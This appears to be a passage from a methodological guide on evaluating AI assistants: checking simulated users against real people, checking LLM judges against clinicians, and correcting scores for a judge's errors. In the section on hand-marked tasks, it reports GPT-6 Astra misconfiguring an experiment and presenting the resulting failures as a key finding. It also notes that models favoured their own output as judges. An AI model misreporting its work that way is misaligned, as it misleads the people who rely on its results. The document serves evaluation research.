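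The trial can't show that P&P Care itself improves anyone's understanding, because everyone in it used the chatbot. Li and colleagues had wanted to compare it with usual care, but there were too few doctors, and many were reluctant to have their consultations recorded. In their earlier rural pilot, in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten consultations reached the end because the network was too poor, a problem that no test of the model would have revealed.

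## Checking simulated users against real ones

A trial with people is expensive to repeat for every new version of a model. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a conversation in which a person worked through a maths problem with a chatbot cost $5.33 to collect. When a language model played the student, a conversation cost about nine cents. Whether simulated conversations can replace real ones depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from them.

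### How a simulated user works

Someone building a simulated user starts by writing a hidden goal and a persona. For Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer with the water bottle, the goal covers what she wants to return or exchange and what she will accept if she can't have both. Her persona is sad and brief. The agent has the shop's policy, along with software tools for looking up and changing orders.

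The two models then take turns. The model playing Davis reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the next message. The agent replies, sometimes after using a tool. The model playing Davis also determines when the conversation ends, by writing an agreed marker. Some designs also cap the number of turns in case the models get stuck in a loop. Finally, the software checks the shop's database and the agent's messages.

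Each step involves a guess about people. Setting the goal means assuming that customers know what they want, writing the persona means guessing how they talk, and choosing the stopping rule means guessing when they give up.

### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports an experiment that tested those guesses by having people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The researchers recruited 451 US adults through Prolific and collected three conversations per task, 495 in total. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in its results came from the customers or from chance.

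The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, according to the automatic check. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, with a success rate as high as 77.8%. A shop that planned around the higher figure would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations but get about 36.

One likely reason is that simulators make the agent's job easier. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, a participant typed just the name and postcode, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message and thanked the agent. GPT-4o needed three turns to the participant's eight.

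The next table compares GPT-4o's habits as a customer with people's.

| Customer messages that ... | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0 | 29.0 | 7 |
| contain a polite phrase | 49.0 | 15.3 | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 | 67 |
| suggest a change of plan | 19.1 | 8.4 | 61 |

The overlap score (the Sørensen–Dice coefficient) is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of both rates, multiplied by 100. For politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Identical rates would score 100. The score doesn't show the direction of the error, so a simulator that was polite three times as often as real users would score the same as one that was polite a third as often.

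The researchers average such scores within four groups of habits: communication style (D1), how much information the customer gives (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). They then add two more components to get the User-Sim Index, or USI:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. ECE is the expected calibration error, which measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator is from its success rate with people. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and average the gaps:

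ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the success rates with the simulator and with people. The absolute values prevent overestimates from cancelling underestimates. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With the simulator, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, but with people it succeeds on 70% and 50%. Both averages are 60%, but the ECE is 0.20.

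The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. When the researchers compared one group of participants with another, people scored 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, so we can't assume that this autumn's models have closed the gap.

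A low total score can also hide a good result on the one measure a reader needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, mainly because it didn't talk like a customer, but its calibration error of 0.081 was the same as the error between two groups of people. Someone who only wanted to estimate success rates would probably do better with it than with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose calibration error was 0.119.

Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person had mixed results. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On a set of 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

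Another option is to train a model specially for the role. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators trained on real conversations that substantially lowered the apparent performance of assistants. These simulators could have exposed real weaknesses, but a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. In the τ-bench comparison, the agent did worse with all four specialised models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

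The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were playing a role and had none of their own money at stake. A GPT-5 judge also removed conversations it flagged for poor role-playing or careless survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject messier conversations, the remaining ones were tidier than those with real customers, and the true gap between simulated and real users is wider than the measured one.

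### What the customers thought

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task, and they often disagreed with the automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

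Both the database check and the customer survey can be wrong about whether an agent handled a request correctly. The check accepts only one final state, so it fails an agent that solves the problem another way, and later audits found faults in some τ-bench tasks. Customers can't see the shop's database or all of its rules, so they may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids or unhappy with a correct refusal. A shop would want both measures, because the check can show whether the right change was made to the database and the survey can show whether the customer was satisfied.

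A simulator can also fill in the survey, but its answers were a poor substitute for the participants' answers. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants and scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did, on a scale with only three steps. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had finished the task. Researchers can use a sample of human ratings to correct a model's ratings, but they would need a separate correction for each of these questions.

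### Customers from four countries

*Lost in Simulation* describes a smaller experiment with more varied people. The researchers chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in nearly every group. Each participant did four tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers removed names and personas from the instructions so that people would talk as they normally do.

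They also found that the choice of simulator affected the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore report a gain of almost nine percentage points just by switching simulators.

On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. The averages are close only because the simulations underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three out of five simulated runs. The calibration error was 15.1 points, about three times the gap between the averages.

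Part of the first error may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each one five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. The sorting can't explain the shortfall on the middling tasks. However, there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

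The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The simulated customers were less accurate for the Black speakers too, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the white speakers. Success rates for participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria didn't differ significantly from those for young Americans, but the calibration error was 18.9 points for Indian participants and 13.0 for Standard American English speakers of the same age.

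Giving the simulated user a name and home city from the participants' country didn't reliably reduce the error. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With real people, those figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who read only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might never learn that real customers misread instructions or do only part of what the agent asks. A better agent could notice and correct these errors.

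### Simulated patients

Simulation did even worse in the medical trial with ten scenarios. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model and ran each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations. They prompted the model to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and instructed it not to invent symptoms or reveal that it was working from a written case.

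These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% for real participants. The simulated patients were also far too alike. The ten patients in each combination of scenario and chatbot were runs of the same model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

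A simulation that was too optimistic could still show which scenarios people would find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a line that predicted people's scores from the simulated ones. With a slope of 1, a scenario that scored 10 points higher in simulation would also score 10 points higher with people. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, and only one was clearly above zero.

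The all-or-nothing scores partly explain those low slopes. If people scored 30% wherever the simulator scored 0% and 60% wherever it scored 100%, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulator had sorted the scenarios correctly. The results for naming conditions are harder to explain this way, because the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means the simulated scores showed almost no relation to people's. But with ten scenarios per chatbot, the margins of error were 0.3 to 0.5, so the test could have missed a weak relationship.

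### Where simulators do better

Dou and colleagues got much better results. Their 107 participants held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, for either maths tutoring or help writing a document such as an email or blog post, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each of these people. At first, its tutoring messages averaged about 90 words, while people's averaged under 16. The researchers therefore gave it a profile of each person, covering traits such as message length and how the person reacts to corrections. With the best type of profile for tutoring, the average fell to about 24 words.

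A separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. The researchers compared its ratings with people's using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. They sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or with each type of document. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

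The result depends heavily on what the researchers compare:

| Rank correlation with people's ratings | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Differences between people partly explain the low figures for single conversations. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 35.3% of these only one got the right answer.

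The rank correlation of 0.37 for the nine writing assistants also understates how well the simulator matched people's ratings. People's average ratings for seven of the nine were between 8.45 and 8.82, so close that their order meant little. The simulator did identify the two weak assistants, and the Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps between ratings, was 0.93.

The correlation would probably be lower than 0.7 with new people, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce. If someone lost patience with a bad tutor, the profile may describe an impatient person, who will be impatient with the simulated tutor too. That would raise the correlation even if the simulator never reacted to the quality of the tutoring. Second, the researchers tried several types of profile and reported the one that agreed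 best with the human ratings, without checking that choice on fresh ratings. A simulator with no profile ranked the nine tutors at least as well (0.97).

Chang and colleagues trained their simulated user, a version of GPT-4o, on human conversations instead of describing people to it. It writes an opening question and then, after each chatbot reply, either picks an answer to the exam question or asks something else. They trained it on conversations about 237 of the exam questions in ChatBench and tested it on the other 159. Before training, it made too few of the mistakes people make. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy across the test questions from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama.

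The average error per question fell to 15 points with GPT-4o and 17 with Llama. Some of this is noise in the human data, since a question could be included with as few as five human answers, so the simulator's true error may be lower. But for Llama, a much simpler method did nearly as well. The model's free-text score alone, with no user involved, had a correlation of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The untrained simulator had a lower correlation than this for both models, and the trained one's was only slightly higher for Llama. The researchers split the data by question, not by person, so the test doesn't show how well the simulator would predict new people.

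A simulator can sound human without passing this kind of test. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small language models on about 88,000 real technical-support chats. Sixteen volunteers compared conversations in pairs and rated the best model almost as realistic as real customers, but a program trained to spot the fakes was right 97.7% of the time. The same small model had written both sides of the fake conversations, so the simulated support worker's messages may have given some of them away. When the program judged only a customer's next message in a real chat, its accuracy fell to 78%, still well above chance. Veyret and colleagues didn't test whether an assistant would succeed as often with these simulated customers as with real ones.

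### Ranking systems and estimating success

SimulatorArena's good results and the poor ones on τ-bench are compatible, because a simulator can rank agents correctly without estimating their success rates accurately, and the reverse. Suppose three agents succeed with 60%, 50% and 40% of real customers, and with 80%, 70% and 60% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly but overstates each rate by 20 points. If the real rates are instead 52%, 50% and 48%, and the simulated ones are 49%, 50% and 51%, every estimate is within 3 points but the ranking is reversed.

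Dou and colleagues mostly tested whether simulators rank systems correctly. The human comparisons on τ-bench each used a single agent, so they tested how well a simulator estimates an agent's success rate but not whether it would rank several agents correctly. A developer choosing between two prompts may need only the ranking, while a shop that wants to promise that its agent will resolve three-quarters of returns needs the success rate.

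In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulator's error changed direction with the difficulty of the task and size with the customer's dialect, so the shop can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. A simulator can still rank agents correctly if its error is the same for all of them, but it may rank them wrongly if it overstates some agents' success more than others'. For example, an agent that asks twelve questions before acting would annoy many people, but a simulator might answer them all without complaint.

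The usual ways of checking simulators can miss this kind of bias. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as approving broken work or favouring a particular agent. They then tested whether sets of quality measures from four earlier studies gave the faulty versions lower scores. No set caught more than six of the ten faults. The set adapted from the User-Sim Index study caught none, but it was designed for customer service, and this test used tasks such as building web apps. All four sets missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks.

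Zhou and colleagues also built their own set of measures, which caught all ten faults. This is weaker evidence than an independent test would give, because they designed both the faults and the measures. When they compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions, the one from SimulatorArena came closest to the reference ranking of the agents, but their own profile-based simulator behaved more like the real users.

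### How to validate a simulator

Anyone who wants to replace people with simulated users has to collect some human data first. The most important rule is to keep the data for tuning the simulator separate from the data for testing it. A workable procedure, combining the better practices in these studies, has six steps.

1. Write down the claim and the largest error that would be acceptable. "The new agent is better than the old one" needs a correct ranking, and "the agent resolves 75% of returns" needs an accurate rate.
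2. Have people do a sample of the tasks, including easy and hard ones from every domain. Recruit from each group of customers who will use the system. To test a ranking, include several agents of different quality.
3. Divide the conversations into a tuning set and a test set before building anything. No person and no task should appear in both.
4. Use the tuning set to choose the model, prompt and profiles. Plant a few faults, such as a simulator that accepts broken work, and check that the chosen measures catch them. Then freeze the simulator.
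5. Run the frozen simulator on the test tasks with the same agents. Compare success rates at each level of difficulty and for each group of people, and report behaviour, success and ratings separately.
6. Set the result beside two others: how well one group of people predicts another, which is about the best a simulator could do, and how well the model-alone score predicts people, which costs almost nothing.

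The number of conversations with real people limits how precisely a simulator's accuracy can be measured. If the agent succeeds in 64% of 150 conversations with different people, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Running more simulated conversations doesn't reduce that margin, so it can't show that the simulator is accurate to within 3 points. Agreement between several simulators can't show this either, because they may all be more patient and polite than real users.

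When a simulator passes, the result applies only to the agents and customers in the test. A new agent may ask different questions, and people may respond differently, so a large change to the agent calls for another small round of human conversations. If the simulator fails and its developers use the test conversations to find out why, those conversations become tuning data, and the next test needs new people.

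## Checking automatic scorers against people

Tests with real people and tests with simulated people both need a way to mark the results. Automated benchmarks use software, and its mistakes become part of the score. When 451 people played the customers in τ-bench, their judgment of whether the agent had done what they asked often differed from the result of the database check. To use an automatic score in a claim about people, an evaluator has to know how often the scorer is wrong and whether its error rate is the same for every system.

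### What the three kinds of scorer measure

Exact match scores an output 1 or 0 and ignores how the model got there. If the correct answer to a question about a headache is "C", a model that guessed C gets the same mark as one that recognised that bleeding was causing the headache. Exact match also requires someone to list every acceptable answer in advance, which is easy for arithmetic and close to impossible for advice.

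A state check misses anything that isn't recorded in the database. An agent that books an urgent appointment passes even if it tells the patient there is no hurry and the patient then stays at home.

An LLM judge can mark the wording too. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the most prominent health benchmark of this kind. It has 5,000 conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and AI companies now report HealthBench scores when they release models. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the model under test gets a conversation and writes the next reply. The judge marks each criterion separately as "met" or "not met". The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points.

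Suppose the headache conversation has three criteria: 10 points for sending the person to hospital, 5 for asking how fast the pain came on and 5 for plain language. A reply that asks the question in plain language but never mentions hospital gets 10 points out of 20, or 50%. A reply that sends the person to hospital but uses medical jargon and asks nothing gets the same score, even though the person could die if they aren't told to go to hospital.

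None of these scorers shows whether the reader understood the reply or acted on it, and about half of the loss in the ten-scenario medical trial came at that stage. Flathers and colleagues warn against treating HealthBench scores, which measure how well replies follow the rubric, as evidence that a model is safe for mental health support.

### How far judges agree with people and with each other

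HealthBench's standard judge, GPT-4.1, matched clinicians' verdicts with an F1 of 0.79, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026). F1 is a kind of average of the share of the judge's positive verdicts that clinicians agree with and the share of clinicians' positive verdicts that the judge also gives. A perfect judge scores 1.

Flathers and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They took the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, collected replies from 20 models and had three judges from different companies mark the same replies. The judges ranked the models almost identically. Any two judges disagreed about the order of only five to seven of the 190 possible pairs of models.

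The scores themselves differed much more. The overall average was 0.524, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.077 higher and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 0.045 lower. Switching from the strictest judge to the most lenient would raise the average by about 0.12, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 when they were the models being tested. A claim such as "our chatbot scores 60%" therefore means little without the name of the judge. The judges can also agree and still be wrong, because all three may overlook the same things.

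*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, or ImpactBench, tries to score AI's effects on people automatically. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) assembled 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour that a judge can look for in a conversation. Of these, 460 are positive metrics, which a model passes by showing a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging someone to reason for themselves, and 349 are negative metrics, which it passes by avoiding a harmful one, such as undermining someone's friendships.

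Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, which makes 4,854 conversations per model and 48,540 for the ten models tested. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns and tries to make the model fail. In one scenario, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course demands a straight recommendation. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, checks whether the model still invites the learner to weigh the options.

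The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of conversations scored on positive metrics and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those scored on negative metrics. Because the simulated user is designed to provoke failures, these rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

To check the judge, the researchers asked 19 outside experts to mark a sample of conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667.

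### Agreement beyond chance

Two markers who never read the conversations would still agree some of the time. If each passed half of them at random, they would agree on half. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker passes a conversation. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With p_o at 0.833 and κ at 0.667, p_e is 0.50. The judge's agreement was therefore 33.3 percentage points above chance, two-thirds of the possible 50.

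The same 83.3% agreement could mean almost nothing with a different mix of conversations. If the judge and the experts each passed 90% of them, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa would be only 0.07. A judge that passed every conversation would agree with the experts on 90% of them, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa, by contrast, can understate agreement when almost every item belongs in one category, because a few disagreements then lower it sharply. For this reason, Flathers and colleagues used a different statistic to measure how well their clinicians agreed on which conversations concerned mental health. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are mostly bad replies that it passed or good ones that it failed. It is more useful to publish all four counts: good and bad replies, each split into passed and failed.

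ImpactBench's 83.3% is also less precise than it looks. A majority verdict needs several reviewers per conversation, and only four metrics had them, with nine conversations each. The judge therefore probably matched the experts on 30 of 36 conversations, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The experts also often disagreed with each other on these metrics, most of all on whether a model had helped someone learn step by step.

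The judge's verdicts also sometimes varied when it marked the same conversation again. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it mark 240 conversations three times each, and it gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of them. It was more consistent on harmful behaviours (90.0%) than on desirable ones (75.0%).

A judge can match the experts every time and still apply a poor test. In 33 assessments of whether the sample conversations properly tested a metric, the outside experts answered yes 20 times, were unsure ten times and answered no three times. On seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning, all ten models failed every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric and the judge before blaming the models, which seems wise. They also say that passing a metric about independence doesn't show that users become more independent.

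### Finding what a reply leaves out

An omission can be as dangerous to a patient as an error, but it is harder to mark because nothing in the text points to it. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. They combined three judge models with three kinds of rubric: a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist specific to each question.

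One of their two datasets, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had noted what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do, and they judged 34% of the answers incomplete. The other dataset was a selection of 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The judges' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench. To be sure of catching 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judge would have saved them almost no work.

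F1 would have hidden this. In the HealthBench selection, 77% of answers were incomplete, so a program that labelled every answer incomplete would get an F1 of about 0.87, higher than the best judge's 0.83. On MedExpert, GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale caught 93% of the incomplete answers, but its precision of 35% implies that it also flagged nearly 90% of the complete ones.

Even when the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons had nothing in common in 30.2% of cases and partly overlapped in the rest. One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the answer would have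 made it longer without addressing the clinician's concern.

The judges' different tasks may explain why these results seem at odds with HealthBench's F1 of 0.79. HealthBench's judge gets a physician's list written for that conversation and only has to find each item. DeLucia's judges, when using the three-point and five-point scales, had to identify what was missing without a list. When they had the physicians' checklists, their AUC on HealthBench rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. On MedExpert, where a model wrote the checklist, their AUC was about 0.50.

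This suggests that much of HealthBench's value comes from the physicians who wrote the criteria, but the evidence is partly circular. DeLucia and colleagues had no human marks for the HealthBench answers, so they used GPT-4.1 and the same checklists to decide which answers were complete. They excluded the high AUC figures from their conclusions for that reason. The MedExpert result, which is the worse of the two, avoids this problem because clinicians marked the omissions directly.

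The strongest judge in the study was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from August 2025. A current frontier model might do much better, but someone would have to show that against clinicians' marks before relying on it. A comparison of reasons would also need a human check, because GPT-5 Mini also matched the omissions in this study, guided by a few examples the researchers had marked.

### When people do the marking

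Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. It has also begun giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the employee standard.

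A model can meet most of the items on a rubric and still produce work that an employer would not accept as submitted. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it.

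In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A state check would probably have passed this work, because the experiment had run and the results existed. Recognizing that the finding was false required a person who understood the experiment.

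The index and the hand-marked tasks cover different work, so the 17-point gap in November doesn't measure the error of any automatic scorer. Separating the effect of the tasks from the effect of the marking would require scoring the same outputs both ways. The sample is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 11 tasks in the October round, so one or two unusual tasks could shift an average by several points. These were also office tasks, not conversations with the public. Still, a buyer who assumed from the tie on the index that the two models would do Epoch's tasks equally well would have been wrong.

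Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. But in the mental health test, judges no longer clearly favoured their own company's models after Flathers and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was. It is safer to use a judge from a different company than the model being tested, and still check for favouritism.

### Correcting a score for the scorer's mistakes

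If people have marked a sample of the same replies, an evaluator can often correct an automatic score. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. The pass rate that the judge reports is a mixture of good replies it passed correctly and bad replies it passed by mistake:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

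Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's replies. Its sensitivity is 0.95, meaning it passes 95% of acceptable replies, and its specificity is 0.50, meaning it rejects only half of the bad ones. The true rate of acceptable replies is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1), or 0.30 / 0.45, which is about 67%. Out of 1,000 replies, 667 are acceptable, and the judge passes 633 of them plus 167 of the 333 bad ones, for a total of 800. The score is 13 points too high because the judge passes so many bad replies.

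The correction is only as accurate as the estimates that go into it. If the specificity of 0.50 came from 100 bad replies, its margin of error is about 10 points. The true rate would be 57% with a specificity of 0.40 and 73% with a specificity of 0.60.

The formula becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. On MedExpert, for example, GPT-5 Mini passed only about 11% of the complete answers and failed 93% of the incomplete ones, so the denominator would be about 0.04. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of about 25 points in the corrected one, so no correction can make such a scorer reliable.

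Scorer errors that differ between models are more dangerous, because they can reverse a ranking. Model A in the table is better than model B, but B's bad replies are harder to spot, perhaps because they are longer and more confident.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Good replies passed, as a share of all replies | 66.5% | 61.75% |
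| Bad replies passed, as a share of all replies | 9% | 21% |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 75.5% | 82.75% |

The judge puts B ahead by about 7 points when B is really 5 points behind. More test conversations would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Correcting both scores with a single error rate would double B's false lead. If the evaluator pooled the two models' bad replies, the specificity would be about 0.54, and the corrected rates would be about 60% for A and 75% for B. Only separate estimates for each model recover the true rates of 70% for A and 65% for B.

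Each group of users needs a separate estimate for the same reason. In ImpactBench, models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often in the teenage scenarios than in the adult ones. If the judge wrongly passed about six more of every hundred harmful conversations in the teenage scenarios than in the adult ones, that difference would appear even if the models treated both ages identically.

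### How to check a scorer

A health service that wants to compare two chatbots with an LLM judge should first write down what makes a reply acceptable, in terms a clinician can apply to the whole reply. For the headache, telling the person to go to hospital might be essential and plain language only desirable. As with a simulated user, the service should also decide beforehand how large an error it can tolerate.

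Next it draws a random sample of replies from each chatbot, with enough replies to each group of users that matters, such as people writing in a second language. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed, because reading only the failures would never turn up the bad replies that it wrongly passed.

People qualified in the subject then mark the sample. They shouldn't know which chatbot wrote a reply or how the judge scored it, because either could influence their marks. Clinicians disagree too, so more than one should mark each reply. For each chatbot and each group of users, the service counts how many good and bad replies the judge passed and failed, then calculates sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error. If the service uses any of these marks to improve the judge's prompt, it needs new marks to measure the improved judge.

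The number of replies to mark depends mainly on how rare the bad ones are. If a third of a chatbot's replies are unacceptable, a sample of 300 will contain about 100 bad ones, and the corrected rate in the earlier example would have a margin of error of eight or nine points. But the clinicians' marks on those 300 replies give a direct estimate of the true rate with a margin of about five points.

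For a single comparison, the service could use the clinicians' marks without the judge. The correction is worth the effort when the service will use the judge repeatedly, for example on every monthly update. Repeated use relies on the judge's error rates staying the same, so the service should check them by marking a small new sample from time to time, and always after a change to the judge, its prompt or the style of the chatbot's replies.

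The service should reject the judge if its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, if the corrected scores are too imprecise for the decision, or if the error rates seem to differ between the chatbots and there are too few marks to estimate them separately. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% is also a warning, since it usually means that the error rates were measured on different kinds of replies from those being scored. If the judge passes, the corrected score estimates how many replies clinicians would accept, but it doesn't show how patients fared.

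### Where automatic scoring works well

Exact match is reliable for sums and other questions with one short answer, as long as someone has checked the answer key. State checks work well for results that are entirely in the record, such as whether the right customer got the right refund.

LLM judges are most useful when a person has already specified what to look for. A judge is much more reliable when asked "Does the reply tell the person to call an ambulance?" than when asked "Is anything important missing?", and a clinician can check a few dozen of the judge's answers to the first question in an afternoon.

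Automatic judges are also useful for repeated tests of one system. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 60% with the same judge and the same conversations, something has probably gone wrong, even if neither figure is accurate. But a two-point fall could be noise, and a change that makes replies longer or more polished could also change the judge's errors.

Automatic scoring can also handle far more conversations than a panel of experts, who could not realistically read 48,540 of them. ImpactBench's results can help researchers choose what to study with people. The models avoided harmful behaviour in 72.8% of conversations about privacy and security but in only 16.3% of those about learning, often because they did a student's work instead of teaching. The experts agreed least about step-by-step teaching, so the 16.3% is an unreliable estimate of how well the models teach, but it is still a good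 reason to test them with students.

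## Choosing and running an evaluation with people

People can take part in an evaluation in three ways, each suited to a different research question: they can compare answers and vote, rate a conversation they have just had, or give their own answers in an experiment for researchers to mark.

| Question | Design | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers do people prefer? | Blind vote | Read two unlabelled answers and pick one |
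| How do people find the system to work with? | Conversation followed by ratings | Use the system for a task, then rate it |
| Do people do better with the system than without it? | Controlled comparison | Do the same task with or without the system, as chance decides |

A health service could try all three on its headache chatbot and get conflicting results. People might prefer its replies to a rival's and rate it easy to use, yet be no more likely to choose hospital when they should. Votes are the cheapest to collect, so buyers will often find votes when they need a comparison to make their decision.

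### Voting between two answers

The best-known blind vote is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor to the website types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to score answers by the same standard.

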